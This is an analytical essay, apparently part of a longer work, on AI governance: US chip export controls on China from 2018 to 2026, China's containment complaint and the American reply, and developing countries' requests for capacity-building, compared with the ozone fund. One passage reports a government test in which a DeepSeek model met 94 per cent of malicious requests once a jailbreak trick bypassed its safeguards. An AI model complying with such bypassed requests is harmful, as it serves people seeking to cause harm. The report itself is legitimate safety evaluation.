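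Irwin's criticism weakens Chang's case on tariffs more than it weakens the same argument about energy. Hardly anyone doubts that coal helped Britain, Germany and the United States to industrialise, so a limit on coal without an affordable alternative would take away a proven means of industrialising. CFCs helped much less, and the rich countries gave them up first and paid for the replacement.

### Why payment worked for ozone

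Pledges to the ozone fund averaged about $150 million a year, while the climate promise of $100 billion a year was nearly 700 times as large. The donors also had a strong interest of their own in protecting the ozone layer. Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) cites an official American estimate that cutting CFCs would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it more than $1.3 trillion in benefits, mainly by preventing skin cancer, even if it acted alone. For Kyoto, it cites an estimate of $325 billion in costs to the United States and $12 billion in benefits. Economists have since raised their estimates of climate damage, but American politicians at the time were working with figures like these.

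The availability of substitutes also mattered, although good substitutes for CFCs did not exist when the ozone talks began. DuPont, the largest CFC maker, had stopped looking for them around 1980 and resumed only in 1986, when regulation seemed likely. Many substitutes cost five to ten times as much as CFCs, and DeSombre points out that they were worth developing only because the treaty guaranteed buyers. Fossil fuels had far more uses than CFCs, and in the 1990s nothing could replace them at an affordable price. Solar and wind power have since become cheaper, so limiting emissions now costs poor countries less than it did at the time of Kyoto.

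A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs and developed many of the replacements. The fund spent much of its money on equipment, chemicals and expertise from firms in donor countries. Those firms could therefore profit from the ban, whereas a coal company had little prospect of profiting from Kyoto. Monitoring a few dozen factories was also easier than monitoring every power station, car and farm.

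The Montreal Protocol's import ban gave exporters a reason to join, and Kyoto had no equivalent. The ban did not bring in China or India without the fund, but it led one Chinese ministry to advocate joining. The fund also made the ban more effective, because once the large producers had joined, countries outside the treaty had almost nowhere to buy CFCs.

Finally, the donors had little to fear from what they paid for. A factory that makes refrigerators without CFCs may take business from an American competitor, but it does not threaten the United States or damage the ozone layer. The same is true of most clean energy, so this condition does not explain why payment worked less well for climate. It does distinguish both treaties from nuclear trade, which had helped India build a bomb, and perhaps from AI, where developing countries ask for computing power, among other things, in return for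 accepting limits.

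## China's case against American technology controls, 2018 to 2026

American governments regard advanced computer chips as far more dangerous to share with China than the refrigerator technology that the ozone fund paid for. Since 2018 they have tried to stop China from getting the best chips and the machines that make them.

The controls first targeted individual companies. In April 2018 the US Commerce Department barred American firms from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecoms equipment maker that had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE stopped most of its operations until President Trump lifted the ban that July in return for a $1 billion fine. Allen told a US Senate subcommittee in *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* that China's leaders treated the case as a turning point and used it to justify their drive for self-reliance.

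Huawei, a much larger company, came next. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, which names companies that American firms may supply only with a licence. In 2020 the department extended the requirement to foreign factories that used American technology to make chips for Huawei. This cut Huawei off from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactured its designs. Until then, Huawei had been close to the leading AI chipmakers. It began selling its first AI chip with 7-nanometre circuits in 2019, and Nvidia, the American company that now leads the field, followed in 2020. The Trump administration also persuaded the Netherlands to withhold from China the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

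### The chip thresholds

In October 2022 the Biden administration extended the controls from named companies to all of China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) required a licence to export any AI chip above a certain computing power and said it would refuse most applications by default. It also restricted exports of the machines used to make advanced chips.

The rule covered chips that crossed two thresholds. The first was a processing score, calculated by multiplying a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 could do 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score was 312 × 16 = 4,992, just over the limit of 4,800. The second was a data transfer rate of 600 gigabytes a second with other chips, which matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once.

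Nvidia responded by making chips for China that kept the processing power but had slower links, at 400 gigabytes a second. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a language model on one of them, the H800. According to *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, American officials concluded that the permitted chips could train models almost as well as the best chips could. In October 2023 they dropped the test of link speed. Rhodium Group's *All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023) explains that the new rules were based on a chip's score and its score relative to its physical size. The second measure stopped buyers from getting round the limit by combining many small, dense chips.

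Nvidia then designed the H20. Its score of 2,368 was just below 2,400, where one of the lower bands of restriction began, but it had fast memory, which helps run trained models. In December 2024 the United States restricted high-bandwidth memory, the type AI chips need, and added 140 Chinese organisations to the Entity List.

The widest rule came in January 2025, in the last week of Biden's term. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes the rule's three tiers of countries. The United States and 18 partners could buy freely. Most other countries would get a fixed allowance of computing power equal to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips over three years, with more for approved data centres. China, Russia and North Korea could expect to be refused. Companies and allied governments protested, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that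 it would not enforce the rule.

### Sales reopened and closed

Trump's policy changed direction several times. In April 2025 his administration required a licence for the H20, which stopped its sale. It later lifted a new restriction on chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare-earth magnets, and in August it approved the H20 again in exchange for 15 per cent of the proceeds. That December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the far more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 per cent going to the government. Under the terms the Commerce Department published in January 2026, a company could ship to China no more than half the quantity of such a chip that it had shipped to American customers. The naval treaties also set ratios, but Japan had agreed to those, while the United States set this limit itself.

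| Nvidia chip | Processing score | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | Restricted from October 2022 |
| H100 | 15,832 | Restricted from October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,832 | Made for China; restricted from late 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | Made for China; stopped in April 2025, approved in August |
| H200 | 15,832 | Case-by-case approval from January 2026 |

These sales fit neither government's account of the policy. If the United States were set on holding China back, as Beijing claims, it would not allow sales of a chip with more than three times the score it restricted in 2022. Washington would also hardly allow such sales in return for a share of the revenue if it thought the chips endangered national security, as it says they do.

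On 16 November 2026, as Trump left for China, his administration tightened the controls again. Chinese companies had been renting chips in data centres abroad, which the earlier rules largely allowed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for advanced American chips at any data centre in the world that will supply a significant amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. Exporters also need a licence to send such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, where the bureau saw a high risk of smuggling, unless the buyer is an American company.

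Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, puts the rule's threshold at a combined processing score of 12 million, or about 760 H100s. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which have a combined score of about 32 million, so a Chinese company can still rent roughly a third of that cluster in one place without triggering the rule. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

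The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributes the timing to Trump's frequent threats against China over technology before such meetings and to pressure on the Commerce Department after reports that it had ignored smuggling. The two leaders had already agreed that year to improve communication about AI risks. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left the chip dispute unresolved.

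### What China calls containment

Xi made the best-known statement of the Chinese view on 6 March 2023, when he told business delegates in Beijing that Western countries led by the United States had carried out "all-around containment, encirclement and suppression" of China. He was explaining China's economic difficulties, and the chip rules were only one of them.

China had been making the complaint more formally at the United Nations. In December 2021 the General Assembly voted 78 to 53, with 32 abstentions, to adopt a China-sponsored resolution on international cooperation in the peaceful uses of technology. The resolution expressed concern about "undue restrictions" on exports to developing countries and urged states to drop any that conflicted with their treaty obligations. The United States and most of its allies voted against it because they saw it as an attack on the export-control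 groups they belonged to.

The resolution built on promises such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's promise of help with peaceful nuclear energy, which is a weak basis for a claim to AI chips. States without nuclear weapons received that promise in return for renouncing the bomb and accepting inspectors, but there is no treaty on AI chips under which China has given anything up. The resolution passed, though more member states voted against it or abstained than voted for it.

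On 18 October 2023, a day after the United States announced its revised chip rules, Xi presented the Global AI Governance Initiative to governments taking part in the Belt and Road, China's programme of investment abroad. The Initiative calls for equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever a country's size, strength or social system. It opposes "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI", as well as technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt supply chains. It also calls on governments to test AI systems according to their level of risk and keep AI under human control. China therefore accepted some limits on AI but objected to some states deciding which others may have the technology.

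Chinese officials used much the same language about the November 2026 rule. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on November 17, 2026* (2026), the Foreign Ministry called it "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction". "Long-arm jurisdiction" here means applying American law to dealings between other countries. The Commerce Ministry also threatened countermeasures and said the rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

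Americans' own statements give the charge of containment much of its force. In a speech on technology in Washington on 16 September 2022, three weeks before the first chip rules, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States had once been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in important technologies. In advanced chips, he said, it must now keep "as large of a lead as possible". Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on the controls in Biden's White House and then joined the AI company Anthropic, used the same phrase before the Senate three years later. Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, noted that China knows it is behind, and asked how America could "keep it that way for as long as possible".

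Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argued that tighter chip controls, along with action against Chinese firms that train their models on the output of American ones, might let the United States and its allies "lock in a 12-24 month lead". States that raise the freeze objection accuse the leaders of wanting exactly this. Anthropic is a private company that competes with Chinese developers and would profit from their exclusion, so its paper is poor evidence of government policy. But the Congressional Research Service, which works for the US Congress, also lists slowing China's development of competitive capabilities among the purposes of official actions. China describes American policy accurately on this point, and the dispute is over whether the United States has a good reason for it.

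### The American reply

American officials justify the controls mainly on military grounds. In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, plan operations, and jam radar. It pointed to Chinese supercomputing centres that it had put on its Entity List years earlier for suspected work on nuclear explosives. Anthropic says that China's army has bought DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of drones. In July 2025 Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, pleaded guilty to selling its products to a Chinese military university on the Entity List.

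The bureau said it restricted every buyer in China, and not just the army, because China deliberately merges civilian and military research under a policy called military-civil fusion, so an exporter often cannot tell who will finally use a chip. This is a serious argument, because a data centre that trains a shopping assistant one month can train a targeting system the next. But it also means that a civilian company in Shanghai with no military customers usually has no way to prove that it has none. India's civilian power stations had the same difficulty when exporters refused them fuel because of the country's weapons programme, though India could at least have ended the refusal by opening all its plants to inspectors.

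The second reason is human rights. American officials point to the police system in Xinjiang, which combines facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of messages to control the Uyghurs and other minorities. The evidence of repression is strong, and in 2019 the United States put several Chinese surveillance companies on the Entity List because of it. But the Xinjiang system is a less convincing reason for restricting the most powerful chips, because the police had built much of it before Nvidia began selling the A100 in 2020. Anthropic's argument concerns the future. Governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and the company fears that powerful AI will remove that need.

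American officials also deny that they are blocking China's development in general. Sullivan said in April 2023 that the measures were tailored, not the "technology blockade" Beijing alleged. Trade figures support him. China imported more than $400 billion of semiconductors in 2024, according to Chhabra, and CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* notes that the rules still allowed sales of less advanced technology. The 2026 rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use. Still, a control that covers a small share of trade can have broad effects if everything else depends on the product. American officials restrict these chips because they expect AI to change the whole economy, so they cannot also claim that the restriction affects only a narrow part of it.

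Anthropic's last argument is that a lead makes AI safer. If Chinese developers are two months behind, an American company that spends six months testing a model before release will lose its lead. If they are eighteen months behind, the company can do the same testing and still be a year ahead, and its government can impose safety rules without fear of being overtaken. Anthropic also thinks China will be more willing to negotiate about safety when the United States is far ahead, and that Chinese companies take fewer precautions. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In an American government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

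The arithmetic is sound, but the leader has to be willing to give up some of its lead to be cautious. American companies also race one another, and a wide lead over China does not relieve that pressure. There is also little historical evidence that a large lead makes the follower willing to negotiate. In 1946, when the United States had a monopoly on atomic bombs, the Soviet Union refused American terms and built its own bomb. The figures on Chinese safety practice are a better argument, since they would be a reason to prefer that American developers lead, however wide the gap. But those figures could change quickly if Chinese regulators demanded more testing.

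### What the controls did

Chinese developers say that the controls hurt them. In July 2024 DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said that money had never been the company's problem, but "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He estimated that Chinese companies needed two to four times as much computing power to get the same results. Wang Qi, a vice-president in Tencent's cloud business, said in May 2025 that tighter controls would widen the gap in the short term. These complaints are credible because calling the controls useless, as Chinese officials and state media often do, would be a better way to persuade Washington to drop them. Xi himself told the Communist Party's Politburo in April 2025 that China must "face up to the gap" in AI.

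China has not come close to replacing the missing chips. SMIC, its most advanced manufacturer, has been stuck at 7 nanometres for years without the Dutch machines. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees American export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. According to Allen, a single American data centre already held more than that in March.

Estimates of the overall ratio vary a great deal.

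| What the estimate compares | United States to China |
|---|---|
| Output of AI chips, 2025 (from Chhabra's figures) | about 400 to 1 |
| Computing power of Nvidia's output and Huawei's, 2026 (Anthropic) | 25 to 1 |
| The same, 2027 (Anthropic) | 50 to 1 |
| Computing power available to each country if controls tighten (Anthropic) | 11 to 1 |

The first row multiplies two of Chhabra's figures, that the best American-designed chips are about four times as capable as China's best and that American companies make perhaps a hundred times as many. The result is hard to reconcile with the second row, which should understate the American advantage because it leaves out Google's and Amazon's chips. "Two orders of magnitude" was probably a loose phrase. The last ratio is lower because it counts the computing power that each country can use, which in China's case includes foreign chips. It is also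 a forecast that assumes stricter controls.

Yet Chinese models trail the best American ones by only months. Anthropic attributes this to loopholes and to copying from American models, although it also credits Chinese researchers' talent. The loopholes were large. CSIS estimated that 40,000 to 50,000 restricted chips were already in China in 2023, and the H800 chip could be legally exported there for a year. If Anthropic is right, the gap should widen as the loopholes close, but it may not if Chinese engineers have simply become better at using scarce chips. Anthropic doubts that ingenuity can make up for the shortage of chips, because developers need computing power to find and test more efficient methods.

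Critics of the controls argue that they led China to learn to make its own chips. Fear of future controls was enough to motivate Yangtze Memory, a Chinese chipmaker. In 2019, when no significant American controls applied to it, the company began removing American equipment from its factories, which occupied more than 800 people at the company and its suppliers. Controls also give Chinese suppliers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, much as the ban on CFCs gave chemical companies a reason to develop substitutes.

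Allen accepts that the controls made China want self-sufficiency more, but doubts that they helped China achieve it sooner. China had set out to build a world-leading chip industry in 2014, four years before the ZTE ban. A 2024 analysis by the investment research firm Bernstein Research found that China's progress in each part of the industry depended mostly on how difficult the technology was, not on how strictly the United States controlled it. China also came to dominate solar panels, where the United States did not withhold any technology. KIEP's *Investigating the Effect of the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls on China*, a South Korean study, found a 32.5 per cent fall in imports of chipmaking equipment, with the strongest effect in regions that had advanced plants and foreign factories. Allen thinks that China's total demand for equipment held up but shifted towards older types. So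 far, the evidence suggests that the controls slowed China in the most advanced chips and had much less effect elsewhere. Over twenty years the balance could be different, because later controls would not work against a China with its own supply chain.

China complains of being denied American chips, but it has sometimes turned down those it was offered. After Washington approved the H20, Chinese officials raised security concerns about it and effectively blacklisted another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. Washington had stopped and restarted H20 sales within four months, and a buyer who expects another interruption has good reason to support a domestic supplier, even an inferior one.

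Defenders of the controls also grant part of China's case, that the gap would have closed without intervention. Anthropic asserts that without the controls China would have had everything it needed to match or surpass American AI. Allen thinks it possible, perhaps even likely, that the first cluster of a million AI chips would have been built in China. Both have a reason to stress how much the controls achieved, but anyone who credits the controls with preserving the American lead must accept that China might otherwise have caught up.

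### Whether a limit would be more denial

Chinese state media have inferred from this history that an AI limit proposed by the United States is another way to deny China technology. This does not follow as a general rule, because a state can withhold technology from a rival and still accept a real limit on itself. From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies withheld computers, machine tools and other technology from the Soviet bloc through a committee known as CoCom. In 1987, with those controls in force, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their land-based intermediate-range missiles, and each sent inspectors to check on the other.

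The comparison is imperfect, because the Soviet Union needed nothing on CoCom's list to benefit from the missile treaty. With AI, the United States is withholding the chips that a limit would regulate, and without them China could not build up to a ceiling. Under a halt, neither side would be building, so export controls would matter less while it lasted, but they would determine who could move faster once it ended. China can also point to the 1963 test ban, which was equal on paper but partly aimed at China.

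The controls are also weak evidence of why an American would propose a limit. Someone who only wanted to stay ahead would keep them, and so would someone who sincerely feared an accident and believed, as Anthropic does, that a lead allows time for caution. The terms of a proposal are better evidence, especially whether they would require the United States to give up something it could otherwise have had. Export controls reduce Nvidia's sales but leave American developers free to train whatever they like, whereas a ceiling on training would restrict the leading companies first.

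China has export controls of its own. It restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, from August 2023, two months before Xi presented the Global AI Governance Initiative. That December it banned the export of technology for making rare-earth magnets, a field in which it leads. If such controls were enough to discredit a country's proposals, they would discredit the Initiative too, but few people in Beijing would accept that they made it a trick.

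A weaker version of the inference holds. Sullivan's aim of the largest possible lead has no end point, and the American rules don't specify any inspection or commitment that would earn China normal access to the best chips. Even the approvals of 2025 and 2026 depended on one president's decisions. A Chinese negotiator therefore has good reason to doubt that China would get chips after accepting a limit, and to ask for guaranteed supplies in the agreement itself. That doubt justifies bargaining over the terms, as China and India did over CFCs, but not refusing every limit that Washington proposes.

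## What developing countries ask for before accepting AI limits, 2023 to 2026

China complains that it cannot buy enough of the best AI chips. Most developing countries have hardly any AI chips and trail China as well as the United States. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, reported that the United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known clusters of AI computers, China 15 per cent and everyone else 10 per cent. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese ones 35 and the rest of the world 13.

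In most countries, a company cannot rent AI chips from a public cloud provider at home. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* describes a count by Oxford University researchers, who found cloud data centres with such chips in 33 countries. Nine had only chips suited to running finished models. South Africa was the only African country on the list and Brazil the only South American one. A firm in Nairobi can rent chips in Cape Town or Virginia over the internet, but a foreign government could cut it off.

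Many of these countries also had little part in writing the early rules. According to Scoop's *AI's $4.8 Trillion Future* (2025), the UN's trade and development body said 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, were missing from AI governance talks. The number comes from a UN advisory group, which in 2024 checked membership in seven initiatives outside the UN and found that the G7 countries belonged to all seven and 118 countries belonged to none. By 2026 the figure overstated the exclusion, because every UN member had been able to take part in the General Assembly's decisions on AI, and 163 countries sent delegations to a UN meeting on AI that July, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

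Developing countries want capacity-building, or help with computing power, data, skills, money and access to models, so that they can develop or use AI themselves. They could make this help a condition of restraint, as they did in the amended ozone treaty. They could also ask for it alongside a limit without linking the two, or discuss it to avoid discussing limits.

### From Havana to New Delhi

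In September 2023 leaders of the Group of 77, a bloc of 134 developing countries that negotiates alongside China at the UN, declared in Havana that they "reject technological monopolies". Six weeks later Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda joined the United States and China in signing the Bletchley Declaration, which warned that the most capable models could do catastrophic harm. The signatories also promised to support capacity-building, but they did not make their concern about safety depend on it.

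The United States drafted the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which passed without a vote on 21 March 2024. Governments resolved to "bridge the artificial intelligence and other digital divides", and called on one another to "refrain from or cease the use of" AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law. That call was a limit of sorts, although it was not binding and did not cover military AI. Poor countries got no right to delay complying until help arrived, so capacity-building was a separate request and not a condition of the limit.

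The Chinese-led resolution of 1 July 2024 dealt only with capacity-building. It called for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. That wording suited China's case against export controls, but the United States still co-sponsored the resolution. The resolution added no new limit on AI, but it was not a substitute for restraint, because it left intact the American text that the General Assembly had adopted three months earlier.

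In September 2024 governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of non-binding commitments on digital technology. Derechos Digitales' *Letter to UN AI Global Dialogue Co Chairs* (2026) quotes the Compact's endorsement of a "balanced, inclusive and risk-based approach" to governing AI. The Compact led to the scientific panel and to a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In it, governments also asked UN Secretary-General António Guterres for "innovative voluntary financing options". The Compact again set limits on AI and help for developing countries side by side, and both were voluntary. No country has to contribute money under it, whereas rich countries owe the ozone fund contributions on a fixed scale.

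The African Union adopted its continental AI strategy in July 2024. It asked member states to write AI laws and set up regulators as part of building capacity, so it treated the ability to restrain AI as something Africa lacked. The strategy mainly covered how Africans would use AI and set no conditions for accepting limits on the largest models. In April 2025, African governments meeting in Kigali proposed a $60 billion Africa AI Fund.

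The BRICS group, which includes Brazil, India, China, Russia and South Africa, met in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025. Its leaders declared that AI governance should "mitigate potential risks and address the needs of all countries". They asked for both together, without ranking them, and added that cooperation should respect each state's own laws. Brazil, the host, was already preparing its own limits. In December 2024 its Senate had passed a bill to ban some uses of AI, including autonomous weapons, without waiting for outside funding.

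The New Delhi summit of February 2026 came closer to using capacity-building as a substitute for limits. The first summit in the series, at Bletchley, was about safety, but India called its own the AI Impact Summit. Nearly 90 countries and international organisations endorsed the final declaration, which set no limits on frontier models. Its main offer on access was a "voluntary and non-binding" charter for the "democratic diffusion" of AI. Digital Watch's *Global Vision for AI Impact and Governance Morning Session Part 2* (2026) reports that speakers worried AI would concentrate power and wealth in a few nations.

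However, safety was still on the summit's programme. Prime Minister Narendra Modi asked for transparent "glass-box" safety rules, according to Digital Watch's *Global Vision for AI Impact and Governance Morning Session Part 1* (2026). The Government of India's *Global South Calls for Collective Action to Shape AI Safety and Standards* summarises a separate session, where ministers and experts discussed how developing economies could shape safety standards together instead of remaining "rule-takers". By then the leading state, the United States, had also lost interest in limits, so nobody was offering developing countries a negotiation that they could avoid. At the previous summit, in Paris in February 2025, the American vice-president, JD Vance, said the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety".

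### Geneva and Shanghai, July 2026

The Group of 77 (2026) set out its position in New York on 8 May, before the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva. It asked for technology transfer "on fair and equitable terms" and warned that measures restricting technology flows "risk widening the AI divide". It also said that "Voluntary approaches alone are insufficient to address systemic risks", which is a stricter position on safeguards than the American one.

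In its Geneva statement, the Group of 77 (2026) called AI "first and foremost, a development issue". It accepted human oversight, transparency and accountability as essential, but said these principles "must be accompanied by concrete support" so that all countries could apply them. So the bloc wanted more than voluntary rules on risk, but on money it asked only for progress on voluntary financing, a weaker demand than China and India made over ozone.

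India came closest to setting a condition. The Tribune's *AI governance must preserve human oversight, uphold human rights, prevent misuse* quotes its minister, Kirti Vardhan Singh, as saying that for the Global South to take a meaningful part in AI governance, "we must first close the glaring capacity gaps". The South Centre, a research body run by developing countries, said in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that talks would be "legitimate only if they enable the Global South to participate substantively", and called for mandatory technology transfer. Both set conditions for taking part in governance, but neither offered restraint in exchange for help.

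Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's science minister, proposed something closer to differentiated obligations. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, she asked for common terms, testing methods and incident reports, with countries free to "sequence implementation according to their institutional capacity". She pointed out that Africa attracted only 3 per cent of the world's data-centre investment in 2024, and argued that a rule that assumes every state has trained inspectors and modern networks would reproduce inequality. Her proposal would delay a country's duties until it could perform them, without attaching a payment.

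Participants in the UN Global Dialogue in Geneva did not negotiate limits on frontier AI. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars, found that they shared an interest in access to AI but offered very little on a forum that could keep AI from threatening peace or security. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of agreement: AI's promise for development, unequal capacity, human rights and international cooperation. More than 60 ministers attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that the United States took part at working level and emphasised adoption and economic growth.

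Most developing countries can gain little by offering to restrain their own AI development. China and India had leverage in the ozone talks because they could make their own CFCs, but a country that has never trained a frontier model cannot threaten to train a dangerous one next year. It can withhold access to its market, its votes at the UN and permission to build data centres. Control over data centres could matter a great deal if the United States and China ever agreed on a limit, since companies might then move their largest training runs to Brazil, India or the Gulf. Niger or Laos would have much less to bargain with than those countries.

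Ten days after Geneva, on 16 July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* lists helping developing countries build AI capacity as a key goal of the proposal. Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, counts 10 African and 12 Asian countries among the founders, along with Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Venezuela and Brazil. More than 100 members of the Group of 77 were not among the founders.

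According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), WAICO's members want AI to be "beneficial, safe and fair". Six of the founders belong to the RCC, a regional communications body, whose *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI. None of these functions would restrain a frontier developer. The WAICO agreement comes closest of all the texts to replacing limits with development, although common standards could later help states check compliance with a limit.

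### Countries that want stricter limits

Developing countries disagree about how far to restrain AI, most clearly on weapons. In February 2023 more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean states, meeting in Costa Rica, called for urgent talks on a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, without asking for computing power in return. That December 152 states voted for a General Assembly resolution expressing concern about such weapons. India, Russia, Belarus and Mali voted against it. India argued that the subject belonged in an existing forum in Geneva, which decides by consensus and so lets any state block a treaty.

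India has an arms industry and rivals on two borders, and it may expect to build these weapons itself. A small island state cannot build them, so it would give up almost nothing under a ban and would gain protection from others. The same reasoning should make small states more willing to accept limits on frontier AI. Lieshout's point about large gaps supports a similar conclusion, because a country that far behind has little relative position to lose.

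Barbados fits this pattern. On 23 November 2026 it hosted an AI safety summit with the UN in Bridgetown. When an interviewer asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a frontier company's models in an emergency, Prime Minister Mia Mottley agreed and said she wanted it to be "a condition of the sale" (allAfrica, 2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. But the strictest text there seems to have come from two rich countries. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* mentions a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" from the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway.

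The Bridgetown summit also went furthest in linking AI limits to assistance. Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risk, with common safety measures, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support so that every country could apply them. Mottley justified combining limits and support by arguing that a state unable to understand or regulate AI cannot protect its people, according to *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026), a Chinese report on the summit. She saw capacity-building as a way to make limits work, which is easier for donors to accept than a demand for compensation.

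Campaigners have sometimes gone further than their governments. Before the Geneva meeting, the Global South Alliance (2026), a coalition of civil-society groups, asked for agreed "AI red lines" on unacceptable uses. Governments were also pressing more for restraint. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) counts 135 leaders who raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly in September 2026, compared with three in 2017. In *Statement*, written for the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns for limits on AI, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the leaders' calls for pacing and capacity-building but wanted practical solutions.

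### What others have offered

At the New Delhi summit, Guterres set a $3 billion target for a Global Fund on AI, a sum he described as less than 1 per cent of one technology company's annual revenue. In November he was still proposing it. Other offers vary widely in size and firmness.

| Offer | Promised | What stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| UN Global Fund on AI | $3 billion | A target; nothing to spend until states create the fund |
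| Africa AI Fund, April 2025 | $60 billion | A target set by African governments, without named contributors |
| United Arab Emirates' AI programme for Africa, November 2025 | $1 billion | One government's pledge |
| British-led AI for Development programme, November 2023 | £80 million | Pledges by several governments and a foundation |
| Google's Global AI Opportunity Fund, September 2024 | $120 million | The company's own grants |
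| Microsoft's investment in the Global South by 2030 | $50 billion | Mostly business investment, on which it expects a return |
| China's training programme, July 2026 | 5,000 places over five years | One government's pledge |

AI has no common fund that records what donors pay, as the ozone fund does, so promises are much easier to count than payments. Some promises are also small once divided by year and country. The 5,000 places China promised, reported in China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), come to 1,000 a year, or about seven for each member of the Group of 77.

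At Bridgetown, participants proposed shared regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power. If a high-end chip costs about $30,000, the whole $3 billion would buy 100,000 of them, with nothing left for buildings or electricity. A single American data centre held about twice that many in March 2025. Divided equally among the Group of 77's members, the chips would come to about 750 per country, enough to adapt and run models for a health service or a university but far too few to train a frontier model.

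Buying the full allowance of 50,000 chips under the now-abandoned American rule of January 2025 would have cost about $1.5 billion, which few developing countries could have paid. For most of them, lack of money is a bigger obstacle than export controls. India, Brazil and Indonesia have more reason to worry about the controls, because they have companies or foreign investors that might want more chips than the rule allowed.

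Open-weight models are the largest offer developing countries have already received, and their developers cannot later withdraw them. Chinese companies have released many of the best ones. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people elsewhere. Models kept on a company's own servers may be more capable, but customers can lose access overnight. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI expects national security concerns to further restrict access to the most powerful models.

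Researchers have proposed more ambitious schemes. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning, Clare and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between sharing the inputs to AI, access to finished systems, and profits. Under the *Windfall Clause*, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, a company would promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinary profit. In their example, it would pay nothing on profits below 0.1 per cent of world output, 1 per cent on profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of output, 20 per cent between 1 and 10 per cent, and 50 per cent above that.

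With world output at $120 trillion, a company that earned $150 billion would owe 1 per cent of $30 billion, or $300 million. If it earned $2.4 trillion, it would owe $10.8 billion on the second band and $240 billion on the third, about $251 billion in all. The scheme would therefore do little for Africa's shortage of chips now, but it would insure poor countries against a future in which one company captures much of the world's income. Companies give up little by making the promise while nobody knows which of them that will be, which eases the credibility problem at the start, but the promise would be harder to enforce against a company that rich.

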